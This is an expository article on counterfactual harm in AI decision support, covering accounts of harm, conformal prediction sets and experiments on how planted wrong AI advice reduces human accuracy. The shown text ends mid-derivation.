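# Counterfactual harm in human-AI collaboration: the requirement that an AI aid must not turn a correct human judgment into a wrong one

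## What it means for an aid to make a correct judgment wrong

AI systems now advise people who still make the decisions themselves. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a rash alongside a model's suggested diagnosis, and a judge reads a computed risk score before setting bail. Such aids are commonly evaluated by comparing how often people are right with and without them. An aid that makes people right more often overall can still lead some people to wrong judgments when they would have been right alone. Researchers call this counterfactual harm, and some recent designs for decision support limit how often it may happen. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the limit from the medical principle of doing no harm. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative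 Uncertainty Quantification*, base it on trust, because an expert who expects the AI to spoil good judgments has little reason to work with it.

A person judging a case with one true answer may be right both with and without the aid, right only without it, right only with it, or wrong either way. Suppose the person judges 1,000 cases and would be right in 800 of them without the aid. With the aid, the person gets 40 of those 800 wrong and 90 of the other 200 right.

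| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong alone | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The counterfactual harm is the 40 cases, which are 5% of the judgments that would have been correct without the aid and 4% of all cases. Both percentages appear in the literature and are easy to confuse. Noorani and colleagues limit the share of harmed cases among those the human had right, while Straitouri and colleagues limit the average harm over all cases.

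Accuracy figures alone show only the difbetween the number of wrong judgments an aid corrects and the number of correct judgments it makes wrong. If a person's accuracy over 1,000 cases rises from 80% to 85% with an aid, the aid could have corrected 50 wrong judgments and made no correct ones wrong, or corrected all 200 wrong judgments and made 150 correct ones wrong. The same rise is therefore consistent with the person losing anywhere from none to almost a fifth of their correct judgments.

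Over-reliance is closely related to this harm, but researchers define it in different ways. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme in which over-reliance means that the user began with the correct answer, received wrong advice and changed their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, defines it more broadly as accepting incorrect advice, which includes people who were already wrong. Someone who swaps one wrong answer for another has over-relied under the broader definition, but the aid has not made a correct judgment wrong.

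Von Felten and colleagues also compute relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which users who start with a correct answer keep it after receiving wrong advice. If the AI was wrong in 100 of the 800 cases above, 40 losses give a value of 0.6. The same 40 losses could come from giving wrong advice 50 times to a very trusting person (0.2) or 400 times to a stubborn one (0.9). So a designer can reduce harm by improving the advice or by changing how people respond to it.

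"Right" in the table means only that the answer matched the truth. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object to judging decisions this way. A doctor may diagnose melanoma because the visible features make it the most probable diagnosis, and the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. The table counts this as an error even though the doctor reasoned well. The objection also applies to harm. A lucky guess is included in the 800, and if well-founded advice leads the person to change it, the table records a harm.

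### Worse than it would otherwise have been

Calling those 40 cases harm relies on a view about harm in general. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, developed this test for lawsuits over children born with severe impairments. He distinguished it from a simpler one, whether the person is worse off than before. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, retells one of his examples: someone wrongfully detains a model, who misses a beauty pageant that would have won her a million dollars. She is no poorer than the day before, but she is a million dollars poorer than she would have been, and Feinberg counts her as harmed. (Perry himself argues for the before-and-after test.)

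The two tests can also give different results for AI advice. Suppose a physician's first thought is wrong, but she would have corrected it after a few more minutes. The AI agrees with her first thought, and she stops thinking about it. Her answer is no worse than it was before she saw the advice, but it is worse than it would have been without the advice.

Whether an aid has done harm then depends largely on what "otherwise" refers to. Feinberg considered a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition less than she should have, and he suggested in a note that the right comparison might be with what the agent ought to have done. In decision support, that baseline would count a harm whenever a poor aid left a person's mistake uncorrected and a properly built one would have corrected it. Straitouri and colleagues instead compare with the same person working without an aid. They never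 count the 110 cases that are wrong both times as harms, since a wrong answer cannot become worse.

Philosophers dispute the counterfactual account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends it against two objections. The first concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but keeps them after the Joker persuades him to. The account seems to imply that Batman has harmed Robin, though many would say he merely failed to benefit him. The second concerns outcomes that another cause would have produced anyway. In Perry's example, two separate fires together burn down a house, and either would have been enough. By the counterfactual test, the person who lit one of the fires did the owner no harm. The same problem arises when an AI aid misleads a clinician who would otherwise have picked up the same error from an outdated textbook.

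Hanna thinks neither objection is obviously fatal, while Ben Bradley, whom Beckers et al. quote, wrote of "counterexamples that seem fatal". Hanna also points out that the account identifies which events are harmful but leaves open how strong the reasons are to avoid them. This narrower point may matter more for decision support. A designer who caps losses at 5% of correct judgments still needs to argue that those losses deserve more weight than the gains the cap may prevent.

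### Nobody observes both answers

The table above is hypothetical, because a real record normally holds only one answer per person and case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D(1) for the decision a human makes with the AI's recommendation and D(0) for the decision without it. The paper reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. Randomisation makes the two groups of cases comparable, which allows an estimate of the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with the assessment. The judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% with it, while the error rate did not change. This result is equally consistent with an aid that changed nothing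 of consequence and with one that made some correct decisions wrong and corrected an equal number of wrong ones.

Another design asks the same person twice, before and after the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from both designs. Where participants answered twice, it counts how often they accepted advice that differed from their first answer. Where a separate group worked without AI, it infers acceptance from the difference between the group averages, so it can't identify which people changed their minds.

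Asking people twice has its own weakness, because the first answer may no longer be an unaided judgment. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 online participants decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with advice, and noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence even the answers people gave before seeing the advice. *Triage Score* (2026), which builds on the same D(0) and D(1), assumes for simplicity that recommendations in other cases do not influence the judge's decision in the current one. The study casts doubt on that assumption, although its sample is small and consists of lay people.

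Straitouri and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate counterfactual harm from observational data without further assumptions, and they build a causal model to supply some. They also reverse the comparison in an earlier definition by Richens and colleagues, starting from the person's unaided answer and asking what the person would have said with the aid. The earlier definition starts from an answer given with the aid and compares it to what the person would have said alone, so someone has to deploy the aid, and perhaps do the harm, before measuring it.

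### Prediction sets and their coverage

Straitouri and colleagues and Noorani and colleagues both build their aids on prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, called the coverage. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, produces sets with a chosen coverage from any existing model. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as a way to turn existing predictions into a measure of uncertainty.

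The simplest recipe is the one with which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, begin. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability of having a cold, influenza or dengue, and suppose a clinic knows the true illness of ten past patients whom the model never saw in training. For each of the ten, take one minus the probability that the model gave to the true illness. This is the non-conformity score. It is near 0 when the model was confident and right, and near 1 when it gave the truth almost no chance. Sorted, the ten scores might be:

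0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.85

To aim for 80% coverage, the clinic multiplies 0.8 by eleven (the number of past cases plus one) and rounds up to 9, so the cut-off is the ninth-smallest score, 0.62. For 90% coverage, the same calculation gives 10, and the cut-off is 0.85. For a new patient, the clinic keeps every illness whose score is at or below the cut-off.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score | 80% set | 90% set |
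|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.45 | 0.55 | kept | kept |
| Cold | 0.39 | 0.61 | kept | kept |
| Dengue | 0.16 | 0.84 | dropped | kept |

At 95%, the cut-off should be the eleventh-smallest score, but there are only ten scores. The rule therefore sets the cut-off to infinity, and the set includes every illness. Ten cases are too few to guarantee 95% with a more useful set.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint distribution, so no order is more likely than any other. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If we rank the new patient's score for the true illness among the ten old scores, and no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to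 take any of the eleven ranks. It is at or below the ninth-smallest old score exactly when its rank is nine or lower, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%.

The argument holds even for a poor model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach their coverage by including enough random labels, but they would be useless. The argument does require new cases to resemble the old ones, so cut-offs computed during a dengue outbreak lose their guarantee when the outbreak ends. Noorani and colleagues add that collaboration can itself change the cases, because people may learn where the AI is strong and change what they propose to it.

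Coverage is also an average. Hullman and colleagues warn that readers often think "90%" applies to the particular set in front of them, when it describes the long-run rate over new cases and repeated draws of the calibration cases. Coverage may be much lower than 90% for some kinds of patient and higher for others. This is a serious problem if the aim is to prevent counterfactual harm. Over 1,000 cases, sets with 90% coverage miss the truth about 100 times. If all 100 misses fell among the 800 cases that the person would have got right, anyone who had to choose from those sets would lose 12.5% of their correct judgments, even though coverage was still 90%. Noorani and colleagues address this by requiring coverage preservation, which sets a separate limit for cases in which the human's own list contained the truth.

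### A changed answer and a lost label

In work on prediction sets, "counterfactual harm" has two meanings. Straitouri and colleagues use it for cases where a person's final answer would have been right without the aid but is wrong with it. Noorani and colleagues apply it to sets of candidate labels. The human proposes a set, H, and the AI removes some candidates and adds others to produce the final set, C. Harm occurs when the true label was in H but is missing from C.

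An AI aid can turn a correct answer into a wrong one without removing the true label from the person's list, and it can remove the true label without making a correct answer wrong. Suppose a patient has psoriasis and the dermatologist's list contains only psoriasis. If the AI adds eczema and she chooses it, her answer goes from right to wrong even though psoriasis is still on the list. Now suppose her list was psoriasis, eczema and ringworm, and she was going to choose eczema. If the AI removes psoriasis, the list loses the true label, but her answer would have been wrong anyway.

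The cases below differ in which of the two they control. Straitouri and colleagues limit changed answers, so they must reason about a choice that nobody observed. Noorani and colleagues limit lost labels, which anyone can count from a record of H, C and the true answer without guessing what the person would have done alone. Their limit covers the list the person receives, not the choice the person then makes from it.

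## Physicians and lay people given wrong AI answers

To study how people respond to wrong advice, researchers usually plant errors in an AI system's answers, or choose questions that the system gets wrong, and compare the people who saw those answers with a second group. The experiment measures counterfactual harm only if the second group had no advice. If that group had correct advice, the experiment instead measures how much worse people do with wrong advice than with correct advice.

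### Errors planted in diagnostic advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without checking them. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six cases.

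Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports mean scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The participating physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

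Only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the 14.4-point overall gap in top-choice accuracy would be about 29 points on the flawed cases alone. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

But no one in this trial worked without AI, so it can't show how many diagnoses the physicians would have got right alone and lost because of the advice. An earlier trial with a similar scoring method, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough baseline. Among the 58 physicians in Pakistan who completed it, those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who also had a language model scored 71.4%. Physicians given flawed advice in the later trial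 scored 73.3%, though the comparison with 42.6% is loose because the two trials had different participants and may have used different cases. It suggests that the physicians with flawed advice did better over the six cases than they would have done alone, but perhaps worse on the three cases with errors.

The Qazi trial instead measures harm against what would have happened if the aid had worked as it should, which is the baseline Feinberg suggested for the negligent doctor.

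A well-known experiment on mammograms also lacks an unaided baseline, because every mammogram came with a suggested rating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong.

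Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning can help physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the recommendations contained serious errors. The first group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

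The nudge helped, though the interval is consistent with quite a small effect. Physicians may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations or accepted more of the right ones, and the overall score does not show which. The second possibility matters because physicians can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The traffic light also gave physicians new information about each case, so some of the gain may have come from a second opinion rather than from more careful checking.

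Some evidence suggests that professionals can do worse with wrong AI advice than they do unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. The next two experiments provide more detailed numbers, but their participants answered puzzles and questions about films.

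### Lay people with and without a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

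In the first of three studies, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and 238 others could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

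The 31.5% accuracy understates the harm of reading a wrong answer, because participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was faulty. When they opened it, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the whole 14.3-point fall (from 45.8% to 31.5%) comes from the puzzles where participants opened it, and accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. This assumption is plausible because, in Shaw and Nave's second study, participants who opened the chatbot at most once were about as accurate as people without access.

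The experiment also clearly shows that average accuracy can improve while people lose correct answers. People with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, against 45.8% unaided, even though it was wrong about half the time. On these figures, if people kept trusting it as much, the chatbot could have been wrong on up to 64% of puzzles before average accuracy fell below the unaided level. Although it raised average accuracy, the chatbot would not meet Nave's description of a good AI system in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong".

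Participants had little sense that some of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose these questions because the language model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could request the model's advice in most of the experiments, but in the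 last one it appeared automatically beside each question.

When participants were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9.2% correctly. Four of the five experiments used a fixed set of three model answers per question. Of these 18 answers, one clearly counts as correct (that the turtle in *Momo* is green) and a second might (that the uniforms are white with blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11% on average, close to the 9.2% observed.

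Participants almost stopped using the option to decline. The table shows the results for unpaid participants in Study 3, with the wrong-answer figures calculated from the other two columns.

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| With AI | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 points, of which 17 correspond to a fall in right answers and 30 to a fall in "I don't know" responses. Counterfactual harm in the usual sense excludes the 30 points, because someone who would have declined to answer had no right answer to lose. That seems reasonable for a film quiz, but in a clinic, a doctor who says "I don't know" may refer the patient to a specialist, and a confident wrong answer can prevent the referral. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

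### What two groups can show about individual harm

Two-group experiments record only one answer from each person to each question, but the group averages still put bounds on how many right answers the advice turned wrong.

Let *p*₀ be the share of answers that people get right alone, and *p*₁ the share they get right with wrong advice. Let *h* be the share they would get right alone and wrong with the advice, which is the counterfactual harm as a share of all answers. Let *g* be the share they would get wrong alone and right with the advice. Accuracy falls by the harm minus the gains:

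*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *h* − *g*

Since *g* cannot be negative, *h* is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, or at least zero if accuracy rose. It cannot exceed *p*₀, because people can only lose answers they would have got right without the advice, or 1 − *p*₁, because every lost answer is a wrong answer given with the advice.

| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
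|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14.3 points | 45.8 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid | 27.5% | 9.2% | 18.3 points | 27.5 points |

Shaw and Nave round the fall in accuracy in their study to 15 points. Of the answers that people would have got right alone, at least 31% became wrong in their study and at least 67% in the film experiments. These minimums treat the reported percentages as exact. Based on Shaw and Nave's standard errors, the fall in their study could be anywhere from about 10 to 19 points.

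The upper limit for the puzzles would be reached only if everyone who would have been right alone went wrong, and everyone who was right with wrong advice would have failed without it. That would be very strange, so the true figure is probably much nearer the lower limit, which is exact if wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer. Wrong advice may occasionally do so, since Shaw and Nave point out that an AI answer that conflicts with what someone expects can make them think harder, and they may then find a mistake of their own.

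When average accuracy does not change, the lower limit on the share of answers that went from right to wrong is zero. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a statistical paper on estimating how many people a change makes worse off, shows how to find a higher limit by using what is known about people beforehand. Suppose half of an aid's users are novices, whose accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and half are experts, whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The average is 60% with and without the aid, yet at least 20% of the experts' answers, or 10% of all answers, must have gone from right to wrong.

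The same calculation works for the Qazi trial if the baseline is error-free advice instead of unaided judgment. At least 14.4% of the top-choice diagnoses would have been right with error-free advice and wrong with flawed advice. This figure does not measure the loss relative to unaided judgment.

### Paying people to be right

Both groups of researchers also tested whether people resist wrong advice better when they are paid for correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Marcoccia and colleagues paid $0.10 for a correct answer, deducted $0.10 for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know".

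| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, unpaid | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, paid with feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, unpaid | 27.6% | 10.0% | 17.6 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, paid | 33.4% | 17.3% | 16.1 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3, unpaid | 27.8% | 10.5% | 17.3 |
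| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3, paid | 26.9% | 16.0% | 10.9 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, unpaid | 27.1% | 7.2% | 19.9 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, paid | 27.1% | 14.3% | 12.8 |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce uncritical acceptance, and by their measure they do. The share of wrong answers that people rejected after opening the chatbot (a rate that *Beyond AI advice* compares across ten datasets) rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. But paid participants also did much better unaided, so they had more correct answers that the chatbot could turn into wrong ones. The fall in accuracy, which is a lower bound on the harm, was 11.7 points without payment and 18.7 points with it. The unaided figures rest on one puzzle per participant, and the difference between the two falls is within sampling error, so it would be wrong to conclude that payment increased the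 harm, but there is no sign that payment reduced it.

In the film experiments, payment reduced the fall by about 6 or 7 points in Studies 3 and 4, and hardly at all in Study 2. The results probably differ from those for the puzzles because extra effort can help someone solve a puzzle but can't help them recall the colour of a uniform they never noticed. So in Studies 3 and 4, payment didn't help people working alone, but it made people with AI less willing to copy. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27.

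Payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. Across the three experiments, paid participants declined to answer 2% to 8% of questions with AI, compared with 21% to 41% without it.

### Judgments abandoned and judgments never formed

Wrong advice can cause counterfactual harm in two ways. One person works out that the ball costs five cents, then opens the chatbot, reads "ten cents" and changes her answer. Another opens the chatbot straight away, reads "ten cents" and writes it down, although he would have worked out the right answer alone. Both were harmed because they would have been right without the aid, but only the first had a right answer before seeing the advice.

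Marcoccia and colleagues recognise both possibilities when they write that people "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached". Neither they nor Shaw and Nave asked for an answer before showing the advice, so nobody knows how many of the losses were of each kind.

The distinction matters because coverage preservation protects the true answer only if the human's own set contained it. If the first person records "five cents" before she sees any advice, a system can be built to keep that answer on her list. The second person has recorded no answer for the system to keep. Asking him for a quick first answer might not help, because these puzzles are designed so that the first answer is usually wrong. He might write "ten cents" and, like the physician whose first thought the AI confirmed, never correct it. The system would have met the requirement, since his list never contained the right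 answer, but he would still be worse off than if he had worked alone.

Asking people to commit to a list first may still prevent some of this harm, because it gives them a reason to think before the advice arrives. How much it prevents depends on how hard they try, and people who expect the AI to fill in the gaps may not try very hard. In the film experiments, unpaid participants answered 10.5% of the questions correctly when they had to request the advice (Study 3) and 7.2% when it appeared automatically (Study 4). This hints that timing matters, but these were separate experiments with different participants, so the difference may have another cause.

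Some of the correct answers people lost were guesses rather than judgments. Marcoccia and colleagues accepted "a car" as a correct answer to what one character drives, and "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle. Someone who didn't know the film and would have written "a car", but copied the model's "Fiat 500" instead, was scored as going from right to wrong. Such lucky guesses, which Hullman and colleagues raise in their objection, probably make up a fair part of the 27.5%.

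Experiments that record people's answers before they receive advice can count the judgments they abandon afterward. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, use an AI chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26 (14%). Because the students ranked a whole list, a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a right diagnosis became a wrong one. Some students might also have changed their rankings on a second look without AI. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced was a poor guide to whether the influence was good.

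*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also recorded decisions before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These are net changes, so people may have given up more right answers than the declines show. Such designs also miss cases where seeing the AI's answer first would keep people from forming their own judgment, because everyone has to answer before the AI appears.

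### Planted errors and real ones

The experiments with planted errors measure how susceptible people are to wrong advice, not how often AI systems harm people in ordinary use. The advice was wrong on half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues gave their flawed-advice group, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and nearly all of the film questions.

Multiplying an AI system's error rate by the harm measured in experiments gives only a rough estimate of the harm in practice. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and wrong advice reduces the number of right answers by 14 to 46 in every 100, the harm comes to between 0.7% and 2.3% of all answers. But both the error rate and the effect of wrong advice are likely to change outside the laboratory. People may check a system less carefully if it has rarely been wrong, which would make each error more harmful, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge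 that they did not test advice that is usually correct. On the other hand, real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, whereas researchers who plant errors at random also put them in easy ones. People would often have got the difficult cases wrong anyway, so wrong advice would do less harm there.

The error rate on the film questions depends on the system. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions. All three got the character's vehicle wrong, but they were often right on the other questions, where copying their answers would have raised people's scores.

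## Prediction sets that limit what a person may choose

In the experiments with wrong advice, people could reject what the AI told them, and their losses depended on how often they did. Straitouri and colleagues study aids that remove this freedom by showing a short list of possible answers from which the person must choose one.

Suppose someone has to decide which of 16 things a blurred photograph shows. A classifier, a program that gives each possible label a probability, assigns 0.50 to "bear", 0.30 to "dog" and 0.12 to "cat", and spreads the remaining 0.08 over the other 13 labels. The aid always lists the most probable label, plus every other label whose probability is at least 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

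| Threshold λ | Probability needed to join the list | List |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | bear |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | bear, dog |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | bear, dog, cat |
| 1 | 0 | all 16 labels |

At λ = 1 the list rules nothing out, so the person is in effect working alone.

A shorter list can raise accuracy because it removes wrong answers. If the photograph shows a bear and someone would have mistaken it for an elephant, the three-label list doesn't include "elephant", so she has to look again and may well choose "bear". She benefits even if she doesn't know how accurate the classifier is. With ordinary advice, people have to learn when to trust the AI, and the experiments above suggest that they often don't.

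The same rule harms anyone who would have chosen the correct answer when it is not on the list. If the photograph shows a truck and the list omits "truck", a person who would have recognised it must give a wrong answer.

### Compulsory and optional lists

An obvious remedy is to let people go outside the list when they disagree with it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also select "Other" and pick any label. The researchers used every list that their classifier could produce for each of 1,200 noisy photographs, which gave 19,200 pairs of photograph and list. They published the resulting 194,407 predictions as the ImageNet16H-PS dataset.

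People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. At every threshold that gave competitive results, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could choose outside it.

The "Other" option let people give some correct answers that the list had left out, but more often people answered incorrectly when the list did contain the correct answer. This comparison does not fully explain the result, since people who must choose from the list also sometimes pick the wrong label. The difference in accuracy is a direct measurement, though, and it gives designers an awkward incentive to restrict people to the list. That version is more accurate on average, but it makes harm unavoidable whenever the list leaves out an answer the person knew.

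### A causal definition of the harm

To define this harm exactly, Straitouri and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that specify how each quantity depends on its causes. The model has three inputs. *V* stands for everything that determines the photograph and its true label, *U* for the characteristics of the person, and λ for the threshold. The equations are:

- *X* = *f*₁(*V*), the photograph
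- *Y* = *f*₂(*V*), the true label
- *C*(λ) = *f*₃(λ, *X*), the list
- *Ŷ*(λ) = *f*₄(*U*, *V*, *C*(λ)), the person's answer

Because λ = 1 means the full list, *Ŷ*(1) is the unaided answer. (In the bail trial's notation, D(1) meant the opposite, a decision made with the AI.) Once *U* and *V* are fixed, the last equation gives the person's answer for every possible list. It therefore defines what the same person would have answered about the same photograph with a different list, even though nobody will ever observe that answer.

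For someone whose unaided answer we know, the harm is the expected value of

max{0, 1[*Ŷ*(1) = *Y*] − 1[*Ŷ*(λ) = *Y*]}

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The expression is 1 when the person is right alone and wrong with the list, and 0 in every other case. Averaged over all people and photographs, it gives

*h*(λ) = P(*Ŷ*(1) = *Y* and *Ŷ*(λ) ≠ *Y*)

which is the same *h* that the two-group experiments could only bound.

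The model does not remove that limitation. If 60% of people label a photograph correctly on their own, and 60% do so when choosing from a list of three labels that includes the correct one, the model's equations are consistent with the list harming nobody. They are also consistent with the list misleading 40 people in every 100 and helping 40 others.

Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" describes the difficulty in general terms. The first rung covers patterns in data, and the second covers the effects of interventions, which trials can measure. Counterfactual harm is on the third rung, which covers what would have happened to the same individual under other conditions. Estimating this harm requires an assumption about how people behave.

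### Two assumptions about shorter lists

Straitouri and colleagues offer two such assumptions. Both formalise the idea that choosing gets easier as the list gets shorter, as long as the true label stays on it. The assumptions apply to any photograph and any two lists that include its true label, where the longer list contains every label on the shorter one.

**Interventional monotonicity** is the assumption that people are at least as likely to be right with the shorter list as with the longer one:

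P(*Ŷ*(λ) = *Y* | *X*, *Y*) ≥ P(*Ŷ*(λ′) = *Y* | *X*, *Y*), where *Y* ∈ *C*(λ) ⊆ *C*(λ′)

**Counterfactual monotonicity** is the assumption that this holds for each individual. Anyone who would be right with the longer list would also be right with the shorter one:

1[*Ŷ*(λ) = *Y*] ≥ 1[*Ŷ*(λ′) = *Y*] for every *U* and *V*

If 60 of 100 people are right with the long list and 75 are right with the short one, the first assumption is satisfied. The second also requires all 60 to be among the 75. It fails if even one person would have correctly picked "bear" from 16 labels but switches to "dog" when shown only "bear" and "dog". This seems quite likely to happen occasionally, because a short list shows people which labels the AI rates as plausible.

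Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by giving different lists to different people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped their photographs by difficulty and found that people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on photographs so easy that nearly everyone got them right anyway. In the later paper, the same check run separately for each true label gave the same result. There were too few answers per photograph to run either check on single photographs. So the assumption could fail on a photograph whose short list contains both the true label and a convincing lookalike, without the failure showing up in the averages.

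No experiment can test counterfactual monotonicity directly, because the same person can't see a photograph for the first time more than once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have some indirect evidence for it: they used the assumption to speed up a search for the most accurate threshold, and the search worked well. But the search still worked when they deliberately scrambled, for every photograph, which answers were right across the lists containing the true label. The threshold it found was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one. This is reassuring for someone who wants an accurate system, but it is little evidence about harm, since a threshold can be close to the best on average while many individuals gain and many others lose.

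### From unaided answers to an estimate of harm

With counterfactual monotonicity, the harm follows from three cases:

1. The person is wrong alone. The list cannot make her answer any worse, so there is no harm.
2. She is right alone, and the true label is missing from the list. She has to choose from the list, so she is certain to be wrong, and the list harms her.
3. She is right alone, and the true label is on the list. Working alone is the same as choosing from all 16 labels. The short list is part of that full list and includes the truth, so by counterfactual monotonicity she is right again, and there is no harm.

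Only the second case counts, which gives the main result:

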